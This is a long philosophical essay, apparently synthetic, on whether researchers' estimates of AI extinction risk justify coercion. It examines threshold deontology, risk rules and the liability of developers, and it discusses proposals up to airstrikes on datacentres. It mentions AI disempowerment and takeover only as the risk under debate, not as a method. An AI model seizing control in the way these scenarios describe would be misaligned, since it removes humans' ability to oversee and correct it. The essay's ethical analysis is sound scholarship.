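# Do Estimates of AI Extinction Risk Justify Coercion?

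## The question and the argument behind it

In September 2026, a years-long debate among AI researchers about how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction became a public dispute in the United States and Britain. Most people think it is wrong to force or threaten others into doing something just because some good would come of it, but most also think there are exceptions when enough is at stake. The underlying moral question is whether a well-placed researcher's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction is enough to justify such an exception.

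The dispute began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned on September 8. In a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), then wrote that Coxon was right, but did not resign. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was worried about future systems and called the risk from present models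 low, as the British radio station Gaydio reported.

Much of the reaction was about whether he should have said it. Many people saw the post as a blunder, or as fear marketing by a company about to go public. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that such a number implies expertise nobody has. Others took the number at face value and asked what follows from it. Axios compared the post to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. The bluntest reply was the Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*.

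Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, cited the 10 percent figure, though he confused Hubinger with the colleague who had resigned. He called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, certification of AI models before release, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty. All of these proposals would ultimately rely on coercion.

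### What counts as coercion

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. Coxon's post was persuasion. A boycott of AI companies, which some critics called for that same week, arguably falls outside the definition too, since customers who cancel a subscription only withhold money they never owed.

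Philosophers disagree about the details of what counts as coercion. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, traces most recent accounts to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick and proposes starting from enforcement instead. An account built around threats fits a fine well enough, but it fits less well when soldiers destroy a building without asking its owner for anything. Proposals about AI include both kinds of act, so it is useful to define coercion broadly, as making people act, or refrain from acting, by force or by the threat of a penalty.

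Coercion covers a very wide range of measures. A licensing law of the kind Khanna wants is at the mild end. It may not look like force, and most of the companies under it would never deal with the police, but it carries a penalty that is ultimately backed by physical force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, recalls a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke about taxes: those who don't pay get a fine, those who don't pay the fine go to jail, and those who try to escape from jail get shot.

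Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, openly favours the harder end of the range. He wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy the offending datacentre with conventional weapons, even if the country were nuclear-armed North Korea. But he rejects attacks on AI companies by private individuals. He reasons that people can predict and avoid lawful force, at its best, because it comes from a short list of known sources under rules they can learn, and that they can't do this with private attacks.

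Whether the risk justifies coercion depends on the form of coercion. An estimate of extinction risk high enough to justify an inspection regime might be far too low to justify a missile strike.

### Constraints and the threshold

Suppose a man's rich neighbour is about to spend a thousand dollars on garden ornaments, and the local clinic could do much more good with the money. The man could threaten to smash the neighbour's car unless he gives the money to the clinic. Hardly anyone thinks this threat would be permissible, and being right about the clinic doesn't justify it.

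Philosophers call the rule he would break a constraint, meaning a moral rule against treating people in a certain way even when doing so would bring somewhat better results. According to McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, a constraint may require a person to do less good than they could, for reasons unrelated to special ties such as family. Preventing other people's violations does not justify breaking a constraint either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that if there is a constraint against lying, a person should not lie even to prevent several lies by others.

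In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, Cook (2017) discusses a higher-stakes case from the philosopher Saul Smilansky. Terrorists are going to destroy a major city, and the only way to stop them is to punish an innocent person. Punishing the innocent is about as clear an injustice as there is, but letting the city be destroyed is also hard to accept.

An absolutist holds that some constraints have no exceptions, whatever the consequences, and so would let the city be destroyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* connects this position with Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the old saying "do justice though the world perish". In most discussions "though the world perish" is a figure of speech, but it is literal when the risk is extinction, which makes AI an unusually hard test for the absolutist.

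A consequentialist holds that the right act is the one with the best results. On this view there is no constraint to override, and the innocent person's fate is one bad outcome to weigh against a great many others. The drawback appears in the garden case, where a consequentialist can condemn the threat against the neighbour only by pointing to further effects, such as fear and retaliation, and has to change the verdict if those effects are absent.

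Threshold deontology sits between the two. Its defenders hold that constraints bind until obeying them would allow enough harm. On this view, the man may not threaten his neighbour for the clinic's sake, but the authorities may punish one innocent person to save the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of torture. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, a person may not torture an innocent to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher whom Cook cites, compares the constraint to a dam. Water can rise behind it without affecting the valley until it spills over the top.

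Defenders of threshold deontology usually set the threshold very high. Cook points out that they therefore agree with absolutists about what to do in nearly all real decisions and disagree only about disasters. Smilansky thinks the view should not be called deontology at all, since it sometimes lets consequences override constraints. Cook replies that the view hardly treats the two as equals if it takes the loss of a city to outweigh one constraint. The label matters little for the argument about AI, which depends on whether there is a point at which the constraint stops binding.

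Even if such a threshold exists, reaching it does not by itself make coercion right. On the standard formulation, consequentialism applies above the threshold, so a coercive act must be justified by its results, and one that does no good remains unjustified. The threshold may also vary. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sliding-scale version, the worse the wrong, the more it takes to justify it. Someone might lie to save a few lives but refuse to kill to save the same number. By the same reasoning, a certification rule for AI companies would need less justification than an airstrike that kills the night staff.

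Absolutism matters mainly for the most extreme coercive measures, those that kill bystanders. Very few people can reject all coercion, because taxes and speed limits are coercive. Someone who would never permit the killing of an innocent person can still easily accept a licensing law.

### What the estimates are estimates of

People discussing AI risk often state their estimate as a "p(doom)". In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) explains that this is shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

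Three outcomes are worth distinguishing. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count the death of nearly all. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. A global catastrophe, as the main forecasting panels define it, is the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. With just over eight billion people in the world, that is more than 800 million deaths, but it could still leave more than seven billion people alive.

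Hubinger's statement was clearly about the death of all humans, but many others are less clear. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if so. He therefore predicts disempowerment under that condition, but describes deaths only as possible, and as affecting most people rather than everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying an outcome. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's because they cover different things. When a single number covers both extinction and disempowerment, the speaker's probability of extinction can be no higher than that number and could be much lower.

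The difference between global catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment also matters for the threshold at which a constraint may be overridden. Philosophers usually state such thresholds in lives. This works for deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe and for deaths from extinction, though extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived later. Disempowerment might kill nobody, so before weighing it against a constraint, we have to decide how bad it is for humanity to go on living without being in charge, which we can't do by counting lives.

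### The argument in five premises

In Smilansky's case the terrorists are certain to destroy the city and the punishment is certain to stop them. Hubinger's estimate, taken at its lowest, leaves nearly a 90 percent chance that AI does not kill everyone within the decade, and nobody knows of a law or a treaty that would surely prevent it from doing so. Getting from an estimate like his to a justification for coercion therefore takes several steps. Set out in order, they are these:

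1. **The constraint on coercion gives way above a threshold.** This fails if the constraint is absolute for the kind of coercion in question, or if any place one might put the threshold turns out to be arbitrary.
2. **The threshold applies to risks as well as to certain harms.** Philosophers worked out the idea mostly on cases without uncertainty, and a chance of disaster may not weigh against a constraint in the way that a sure disaster does.
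3. **The probability of AI extinction is high enough.** Published figures run from close to zero to near certainty, and the right one may be too low.
4. **Whoever coerces is entitled to act on that estimate.** A person can be right about a danger and still have no authority to impose that judgment on people who reasonably disagree.
5. **The coercion would remove enough of the risk and is necessary.** A ban in one country may only move the work to another, and where a ban would succeed, something milder might have succeeded too.

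If all five premises hold, the coercion is permissible, but they must all hold for the same act. The argument is easiest to misuse when the act changes between the premises and the conclusion. For example, nearly everyone accepts the first premise for a licensing law, but that doesn't commit them to accepting it for airstrikes.

The premises also depend on one another. What counts as "high enough" in the third depends on where the threshold lies and how it treats risk, so no estimate, however well founded, can satisfy that premise by itself. Hubinger's post bears directly only on the third premise. People who accept his figure can still disagree about everything else, and people who think the danger is far greater can reject some kinds of coercion outright. Yudkowsky, for example, rejects private violence against AI companies, partly on the basis of the fifth premise: if one company went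 out of business, others would buy its chips, and being more certain of disaster would not change that.

The fourth premise also bears on the September dispute. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon objected partly that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI of this kind. Who may impose a risk on everyone else is much the same problem of authority as who may use force to stop them. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). Whatever one thinks of their estimates, asking a body with recognised authority to act meets the fourth premise better than acting alone would.

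Some coercion can be justified without estimates of extinction risk. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports security experts who say that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that AI agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, but still wants action against the companies because such agents could do damage without superintelligence. A government can license a dangerous product for ordinary reasons of public safety, as it does with aircraft, and those reasons would hold even if every extinction estimate were worthless. Measures that ordinary harms could not justify, such as a worldwide ban on superintelligence or an attack on another country's datacentre, have to be justified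 by the estimates.

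## Where the threshold lies and how it applies to a risk

Threshold deontologists hold that some number of deaths is enough to lift a constraint, but few of them say what the number is. Thomas Nagel is an exception. In a passage quoted in Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, he allows the intentional killing of an innocent person only when nothing else would avert a great evil, such as the deaths of fifty innocent people. Others use a thousand as a round figure. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes Michael Moore's threshold for killing or torturing an innocent person only as some sufficiently large number, more than two or three.

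These are thresholds for killing and torture, and the threshold for a fine or a licensing rule should be much lower. But philosophers have mostly argued about killing, so the numbers below are for killing unless otherwise noted.

### Is any number arbitrary?

Ellis imagines terrorists who threaten to kill a hostage unless you murder someone else. Most people would say that you must not do it. Now suppose there are two hostages, then three, and so on up to a plane with 400 people, at which point a threshold deontologist says that you may. At some number, the act has changed from wrong to right. Ellis argues that nobody can give a reason for choosing one number over another, and that the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a 2018 chapter, summarizes a similar objection from Alexander, that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary",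 something deontologists add to escape counterexamples.

The objection depends on what the threshold is supposed to compare. For a deontologist, murder is wrong because of the kind of act it is, not because of its results, whereas the deaths of the hostages are a result. Ellis doubts that anyone can weigh the two against each other. He contrasts this with speed limits. A speed limit exists to protect life, so when someone breaks it to get a heart-attack patient to hospital, we can compare the danger on the road with the danger to the patient, even if we disagree about the answer.

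One reply is that wise people settle such cases by judgement. Ellis thinks this is bluff, because people need considerations to base a judgement on and the deontologist hasn't supplied any. Another reply is that there is a correct number, perhaps 27, which we happen not to know. But it is hard to imagine what we could learn about 27 deaths that would show that 27 is the right number.

The most popular reply appeals to vagueness. No single hair separates being bald from not being bald, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, murdering one to save one could be clearly wrong and murdering one to save 400 clearly right, with no sharp line between them. Ellis accepts that the change might be gradual, but he answers that a blurry range needs a reason as much as a sharp line does. There would still have to be a reason why it runs from about 50 to 60 rather than from 7 to 20. The way people use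 colour words settles roughly where red turns into orange, but agreement can't settle a moral question in that way, since a person must be able to ask whether everyone around them is mistaken. For the same reason, polling people about where they would put the threshold wouldn't be enough.

A different reply appeals to the sliding-scale version of threshold deontology, in which the threshold depends on the gravity of the wrong. This explains why thresholds differ, and it makes the threshold look more like the ordinary weighing of a serious wrong against a serious harm than an added exception. But it requires a ratio for weighing wrongs against deaths. If killing one innocent person weighs as much as letting a thousand die, Ellis can ask why the number is a thousand rather than nine hundred.

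There is some reason to think an exchange rate exists, even if nobody can say what it is. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar imagines that you can save a national park from mining only by setting off an explosive that will kill an innocent person. Suppose the beauty of the park and the wrong of killing could not be compared at all. Then even a tiny chance of killing someone couldn't be compared with the park, because if it could, you could raise the chance step by step until the two were about equal, and you would have found the rate. Almost everything we do carries some tiny chance of killing someone, so we could never decide anything. Lazar concludes that the considerations must be at least roughly comparable. This seems right, but it doesn't explain where fifty or a thousand comes from.

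Ellis's own solution is to model this part of morality on law. Legislators often have to pick a number. The aim of a law gives them a sensible range, and they may choose arbitrarily within it. This is good enough for a parliament deciding how safe an AI model must be before release, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to kill.

The exact threshold matters a great deal when extinction is only a possibility. It would matter little if extinction were certain, because about 8.2 billion people are alive, which is 164 million times Nagel's figure and far above any threshold anyone has proposed.

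### Two rules for a risk

There are two simple ways to extend a threshold from harms that are certain to risks. Let T be the number of deaths at which a constraint stops applying when the deaths are certain, D the number of deaths in the disaster, and p the disaster's probability. Suppose for simplicity that the coercion would remove the whole risk.

- **Expected-harm rule:** the constraint gives way when p × D ≥ T.
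- **Probability cut-off rule:** the constraint gives way when D ≥ T and p ≥ t, where t is a fixed probability such as 10 percent.

Take T to be one million deaths, which is far higher than Nagel's fifty. On the expected-harm rule, a risk of extinction is then enough when p × 8.2 billion ≥ 1 million, which means a probability of about 0.012 percent, or one in 8,200. The probability depends entirely on T:

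| Threshold T (deaths) | Probability of extinction needed on the expected-harm rule |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 164 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 (0.012 percent) |
| 100 million | 1 in 82 (1.2 percent) |
| 820 million | 1 in 10 (10 percent) |

Under the expected-harm rule, the required chance of extinction is 10 percent only if a constraint would hold even when breaking it would prevent the certain deaths of 819 million people. Hardly any threshold deontologist would say this about the constraint against killing one person, let alone the one against imposing a fine. The arbitrary choice of threshold, which was harmless when the deaths were certain, now determines whether the required chance of extinction is one in 164 million or one in ten.

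The two rules differ most at small probabilities. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. That is well over a threshold of one million, but a 10 percent cut-off would rule out coercion.

### The case for multiplying, and where it leads

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, thinks that moderate deontologists can adopt the usual way of dealing with risk, which is to multiply a consideration's weight by its probability. If breaking a promise counts against an act with a certain weight, then a 30 percent chance of breaking it counts with 30 percent of that weight. Constraints can still be very hard to override on this approach, as long as none has infinite weight.

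A more direct argument compares two machines. The first will certainly kill one million people, picked by lottery from the whole world. The second has a one in 8,200 chance of killing everybody and otherwise does nothing. Each person has the same one in 8,200 chance of dying from either machine. If death by the second machine is also slightly more painful, everyone has a reason to prefer the first. The second machine therefore seems worse, so if a million certain deaths would justify coercion, a one in 8,200 chance of extinction should too.

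This argument adapts one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives about benefits. It relies on three assumptions: that a prospect that is worse for every person is worse overall, that picking the victims by lottery doesn't change how bad their deaths are, and that "worse than" is transitive. People who dislike the conclusion will probably reject the first. They can say that what matters is how things turn out, and that with the all-or-nothing machine nobody dies 8,199 times out of 8,200. A deontologist might also accept that the machine is worse but deny that this lifts a constraint.

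The problem with the expected-harm rule is that it lets very small probabilities of very large disasters override everything else. It is easy to think of a physics experiment or a strain of virus that, for all anyone can show, has a one in 8,200 chance of ending the world. Nobody could establish that the chance was instead one in 10,000, which would be too low to meet the threshold. The rule can also be used to argue against the coercion. A missile strike on a datacentre in a nuclear-armed country carries some chance of starting a war that kills everyone, and a chance of one in a few thousand would count as heavily as the danger the strike was meant to prevent.

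Philosophers call the general attitude *fanaticism*. A fanatic would give up any certain good for a chance of a larger one, however small the chance, if the larger good were large enough, and similarly for harms. If only living people count, the expected-harm rule isn't strictly fanatical about extinction, because D can't exceed 8.2 billion and p therefore can't fall below T divided by 8.2 billion, though this minimum is still very low.

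The encyclopedia describes two standard ways to avoid fanaticism. One is a cut-off rule, which ignores probabilities below a certain level. The other is to limit how much any outcome can count. A limit makes sense for money, since another million means little to a billionaire, but it is odd to say that saving a third person's life counts for less because you have already saved two. Fanaticism has problems too. A fanatic will prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results, and will sometimes pay not to learn something.

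### Splitting and bundling

The probability cut-off rule excludes tiny probabilities. One objection is that the cut-off t is as arbitrary as T was. A more serious objection is that the rule's verdict depends on how people divide up the risk.

Philosophers first developed this objection for a slightly different cut-off, on the chance that an act breaks a constraint. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published the best-known case in 2006. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting. You may shoot a skier who intends murder, but not an innocent one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the cut-off is a 5 percent chance of killing an innocent skier, and each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. Then you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is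 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, so you may not shoot both. If the cut-off applied only to single acts, you would be permitted to shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. Even if the chance of punishing an innocent person in each trial is a thousandth of the permitted level, the combined risk over millions of trials will far exceed that level. Giving each person a limited budget of risk doesn't avoid this problem, because a juror who had already voted to convict in one trial would then need stronger evidence in the next.

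For AI, the cut-off that matters applies to the chance of the disaster rather than the chance that the coercion breaks a constraint. People who order a missile strike or a criminal penalty know they are using force, but they don't know whether the disaster would otherwise have happened. The objection still applies to this cut-off. Lazar asks what would stop someone from dividing an unlikely outcome into ever more specific ones until each is unlikely enough to ignore. A 12 percent chance of extinction from AI could be divided into 4 percent through a pandemic, 4 percent through war and 4 percent through other means, each below a 10 percent cut-off. The risk could also be divided by time, since a steady risk that comes to 10 percent over a decade is only about 1 percent in any one year.

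Bundling risks has the opposite effect. Suppose ten companies each create an independent 2 percent chance of extinction. Under a 10 percent threshold, nobody may coerce any of them when each company is assessed separately. Their combined risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so the same threshold permits coercing all ten when they are assessed together.

A defender of the cut-off could answer that the coercive act determines how to group the risks, so we should ask how much risk that act would remove. This stops people from redrawing the categories to suit themselves, but it makes a ban on ten companies easier to justify than a ban on one, which seems backwards. It conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right". By that principle, if it is wrong to stop each of two companies whether or not you stop the other, then it should be wrong to stop both.

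### Five replies

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith in 2008. They keep a cut-off but reject adding up risks to different people, because they think the chance of wronging each particular person is what matters. On their view, you may shoot both skiers, since neither has more than a 4 percent chance of being an innocent victim and no single person faces the combined 7.8 percent risk and could complain about it.

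Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit on risk is 10 percent per person, he must not shoot the brother but may have the city destroyed, since each civilian in the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of being killed. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a similar case in which driving to a shop releases a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Surely you may not drive there to buy running shoes, even though each person's risk is only about one in seven billion.

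The reply has a further weakness when the risk is extinction. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch can explain why risks to different people don't add up, but Huemer points out that their explanation doesn't apply when several acts endanger the same person. If ten AI companies might each cause extinction, they all endanger the same 8.2 billion people.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, rejects the claim that any cut-off must be arbitrary and derives one from *stochastic dominance*. This principle favors an option that is at least as likely as another to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket gives you the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, so there is no good reason to choose the heads ticket. Now suppose you have tickets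 to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is better than anything unrelated to duty, and breaking one is worse. If the chance that you promised is 50 percent or more, helping her stochastically dominates going to the game, so you must help. Below 50 percent this no longer follows. The cut-off moves in more complicated cases, for example to 40 percent if your team might lose and spoil the afternoon.

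Tarsney also rejects judging a set of choices by their combined risk. He evaluates each choice separately, so shooting the two skiers is permissible if shooting each of them is, even with a single bullet. He admits the awkward result that if you could hit only both skiers or neither, you would have just one choice, and shooting might be wrong. He also grants that 50 percent is much too lenient for a judge who may be sentencing an innocent person, and says that deontologists can add stricter requirements. His figure is for the chance of breaking a constraint, and it doesn't provide a value of t for the chance of a disaster that would lift a constraint.

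Tenenbaum rejects the multiplication. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, as an investor wants returns, but a deontologist isn't trying to maximise anything. On his view, changing the risk an act carries can change what kind of act it is. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. One may not kill, one may endanger a life only for a very significant good, such as stopping a murderer in a car chase, and one may impose trivial risks for small benefits. The boundaries between these acts are vague, and he thinks it plausible that a very small difference in probability can't by itself make a forbidden act permissible.

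Tenenbaum also accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even when each act is permissible. In his example, a man brings his dog to a large office where one unknown colleague is allergic and would be in danger only if she got stuck in a lift with them. The risk from one ride is negligible, but if the man becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day, he is doing something different. For AI, this would mean asking whether a company is endangering humanity, rather than whether the probability is 9 or 11 percent. That seems closer to how people argue, but whether this test would exclude tiny probabilities is less clear. Tenenbaum suggests that when the stakes rise, a person may no longer count as knowing that an act is safe. If so, hardly anyone could know this when the stakes are extinction.

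Lazar still multiplies harms by their probabilities, but he rejects standard decision theory's instruction to choose whatever has the highest expected value on a single scale. He thinks a reason's power to *justify* an act can differ from its power to *require* one. Saving ten people from a runaway trolley can justify diverting it towards two others. You may also save your own son instead of the ten, but you may not kill two people to save your son. These judgements look inconsistent on a single scale, but they make sense if the two powers differ. Applied to coercion, this distinction means that a high enough expected harm might make force permissible without making it a duty. Tiny probabilities remain a problem, since Lazar discounts harms in strict proportion to their probability and would handle any exceptions by changing how much the outcomes count.

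Lee-Stronach proposes such a change in *Morality, Uncertainty*. He rejects the assumption that a good result counts equally whatever else is true of the act. If you torture a child to make society happier, the happiness counts for little or nothing in your favour, because of how you brought it about. One version of his view sets a ceiling on how much the good done by wrongful means can count towards justifying the act. As more people benefit, the total approaches the ceiling but never reaches it. Unlike an ordinary ceiling on the value of lives, this one doesn't imply that the third person you rescue matters less than the first, because it limits only what a wrongdoer can claim as a justification.

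Lee-Stronach defends absolute constraints by placing the ceiling, b, below the weight of the wrong, w. A threshold deontologist could place it above w instead. Preventing a disaster with probability p then counts for at most p × b, even if the disaster would kill everyone, so coercion is permissible only if p is at least w/b. If killing a bystander weighs a tenth as much as the ceiling, the probability must be at least 10 percent. If a licensing rule weighs a thousandth as much, 0.1 percent could be enough. This works like a probability cut-off that depends on how bad the coercion is. Bundling acts of coercion doesn't make them easier to justify, as long as coercing ten companies weighs ten times as much as coercing one.

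This looks like the most promising repair for the question about AI, but it has two problems. Nobody has a principled way to set b or w, so the arbitrariness remains. And close to the ceiling, a small gain in probability outweighs any number of lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, views with a ceiling imply that for some number of people, a given chance of saving them is better than a one-hundredth smaller chance of saving any larger number.

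### Does extinction count as more than 8.2 billion deaths?

A disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would cause about 8.1 billion deaths. If only deaths count, it would be almost as bad as extinction. Many people think extinction would be far worse, because nobody would live afterwards.

Whether they are right depends partly on whether it is a loss when people who could have had good lives never exist. It is an enormous loss on a view that adds up all the welfare there will ever be. On another common view, we are obliged not to create bad lives but not obliged to create good ones, and people who never exist have no complaint. On a view in between, the end of humanity would be a great loss because of everything that would come to nothing, but each unborn person would not count as a death.

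Whether future lives count makes a big difference to the expected-harm rule and almost none to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives and that each counts as much as a death. With T at one million, the probability needed drops from one in 8,200 to about one in ten million. Because the number of people who might live in the future has no obvious limit, the probability needed has no lower limit either, and the rule becomes fanatical after all. Under the probability cut-off rule, 8.2 billion deaths already exceed any plausible T, so additional lives change nothing. Under a rule with a ceiling, additional lives could raise the total slightly, but not past the ceiling.

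Counting future people also makes the expected-harm rule much harder to use. When the stakes are that large, a tiny error in the probability can change whether the rule permits coercion, and nobody can estimate the long-run effects of a treaty or a missile strike to one part in ten million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem *cluelessness*, and illustrates one form of it with neolithic people trying to predict their effects on the twenty-first century. A threshold deontologist who wants a usable rule has good reason to leave future generations out of the calculation, even if it would be a real loss if those people never existed.

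### Views that do not add harms together

Everything so far assumes that harms to different people add up to a larger harm, which some philosophers deny. John Taurek, whom Tenenbaum cites, denied that you ought to save three people rather than one simply because three is more. Contractualists, who ask which rules no individual could reasonably reject, typically compare people's complaints one at a time, so that many small complaints can't outweigh a single large one.

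For them the figure of 8.2 billion is irrelevant, and neither of the rules above applies, since each contains a total. Each living person can still complain that someone is exposing them to a probability p of death. With extinction, each person's risk is as large as the risk of the disaster itself, whereas in Tenenbaum's virus case each person's risk was tiny although a death was nearly certain.

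At 10 percent, that complaint is much stronger than a company's complaint about having to certify its models. At 0.012 percent, it is harder to say which is stronger. People often accept small risks of death for minor benefits, for example when they cycle to a shop to save half an hour, and a rule against imposing such risks would forbid driving.

Killing is different because an airstrike on a datacentre would certainly kill a night worker there, while everyone else faces a 10 percent chance of dying. If we compare individual complaints before the outcome is known, the worker's is stronger, and it doesn't matter that billions of people have the weaker one. Some contractualists instead compare what people actually lose, and if extinction came, each victim would have lost as much as the worker. But these contractualists would still have to justify the killing to the worker's family in the nine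 cases out of ten in which extinction would not have happened. Both comparisons assume that the worker has done nothing to lose their protection against force.

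## Who may be coerced: those who create the risk and everyone else

The datacentre's night worker is a bystander, unlike a drunk man getting into his car. The police may take the drunk man's keys even though drunk drivers usually get home without hurting anyone, and nobody thinks the police first have to show that a thousand lives are at stake. He has no complaint when someone stops him, because he was about to endanger other people for no good reason.

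Philosophers call him *liable*, meaning that he has lost some of his protection against force because he is responsible for a threat to others. Liability is different from punishment, and a person can be liable without being bad. It permits only force that is necessary to remove the threat and proportionate to it. The police may not break the man's legs if taking his keys would be enough, and they may not shoot him over a small chance that he would hit someone.

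If AI developers are liable in this way, much of the coercion that people propose for them can be justified without a catastrophe exception. The thresholds of fifty, a thousand or a million deaths are for overriding the constraint against harming people who are not liable.

### The defensive argument

According to the argument for treating developers as liable, a company that builds sufficiently advanced AI imposes a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. Anyone who does that without adequate justification is liable to proportionate measures to prevent it. A state may therefore use such measures against the company even when the risk is far too low to justify coercing bystanders. Who may use these measures is a separate question, and private violence raises further problems.

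Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the first step with a taxi ride. A drawbridge is starting to lift, and the driver asks you and your family whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. The driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products may put at risk.

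Nobody could get eight billion people to consent to the risk from AI. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without vetoes, some people will bear risks they never accepted. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit this case. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it.

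Imposing a risk on people without their individual consent can't be enough to make someone liable to coercion. A sober driver also imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and nobody may take her keys, so we need to know what makes the drunk driver different. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, collects the principles that philosophers have proposed for when one person may expose another to a risk. One requires that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Another requires that the risk belong to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Others require that the harm can be reversed, repaired or compensated, or that the person imposing the risk doesn't gain arbitrary power over which safe options others have.

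Sober driving does fairly well on most of these criteria. Nearly everyone benefits from the roads, the same rules bind every driver, and insurance pays for much of the damage. Building AI with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction does badly, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate and a few companies would decide how safe everyone else can be. Only the comparison of benefits and harms is open to serious dispute, since advanced AI might save a great many lives.

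The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson's willingness to run a risk also doesn't entitle him, or a company that agrees with him, to run it on behalf of everyone else.

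The defensive argument therefore needs a threshold above which imposing risk on others is wrong. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have had to choose one.

### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

In the 1980s, a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned British nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the country's safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to tolerate. The regulator published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The document distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible.

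The table compares the limits in the revised version with Hubinger's estimate. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, gives every person alive about a 1 in 95 chance of dying from it each year.

| Chance of death in a year | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| About 1 in 95 | Extinction risk of 10 percent over a decade |
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend |
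| 1 in 1,000 | The most that HSE would tolerate for any large group of workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most it would tolerate for a member of the public from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Its benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | A risk it regards as broadly acceptable |

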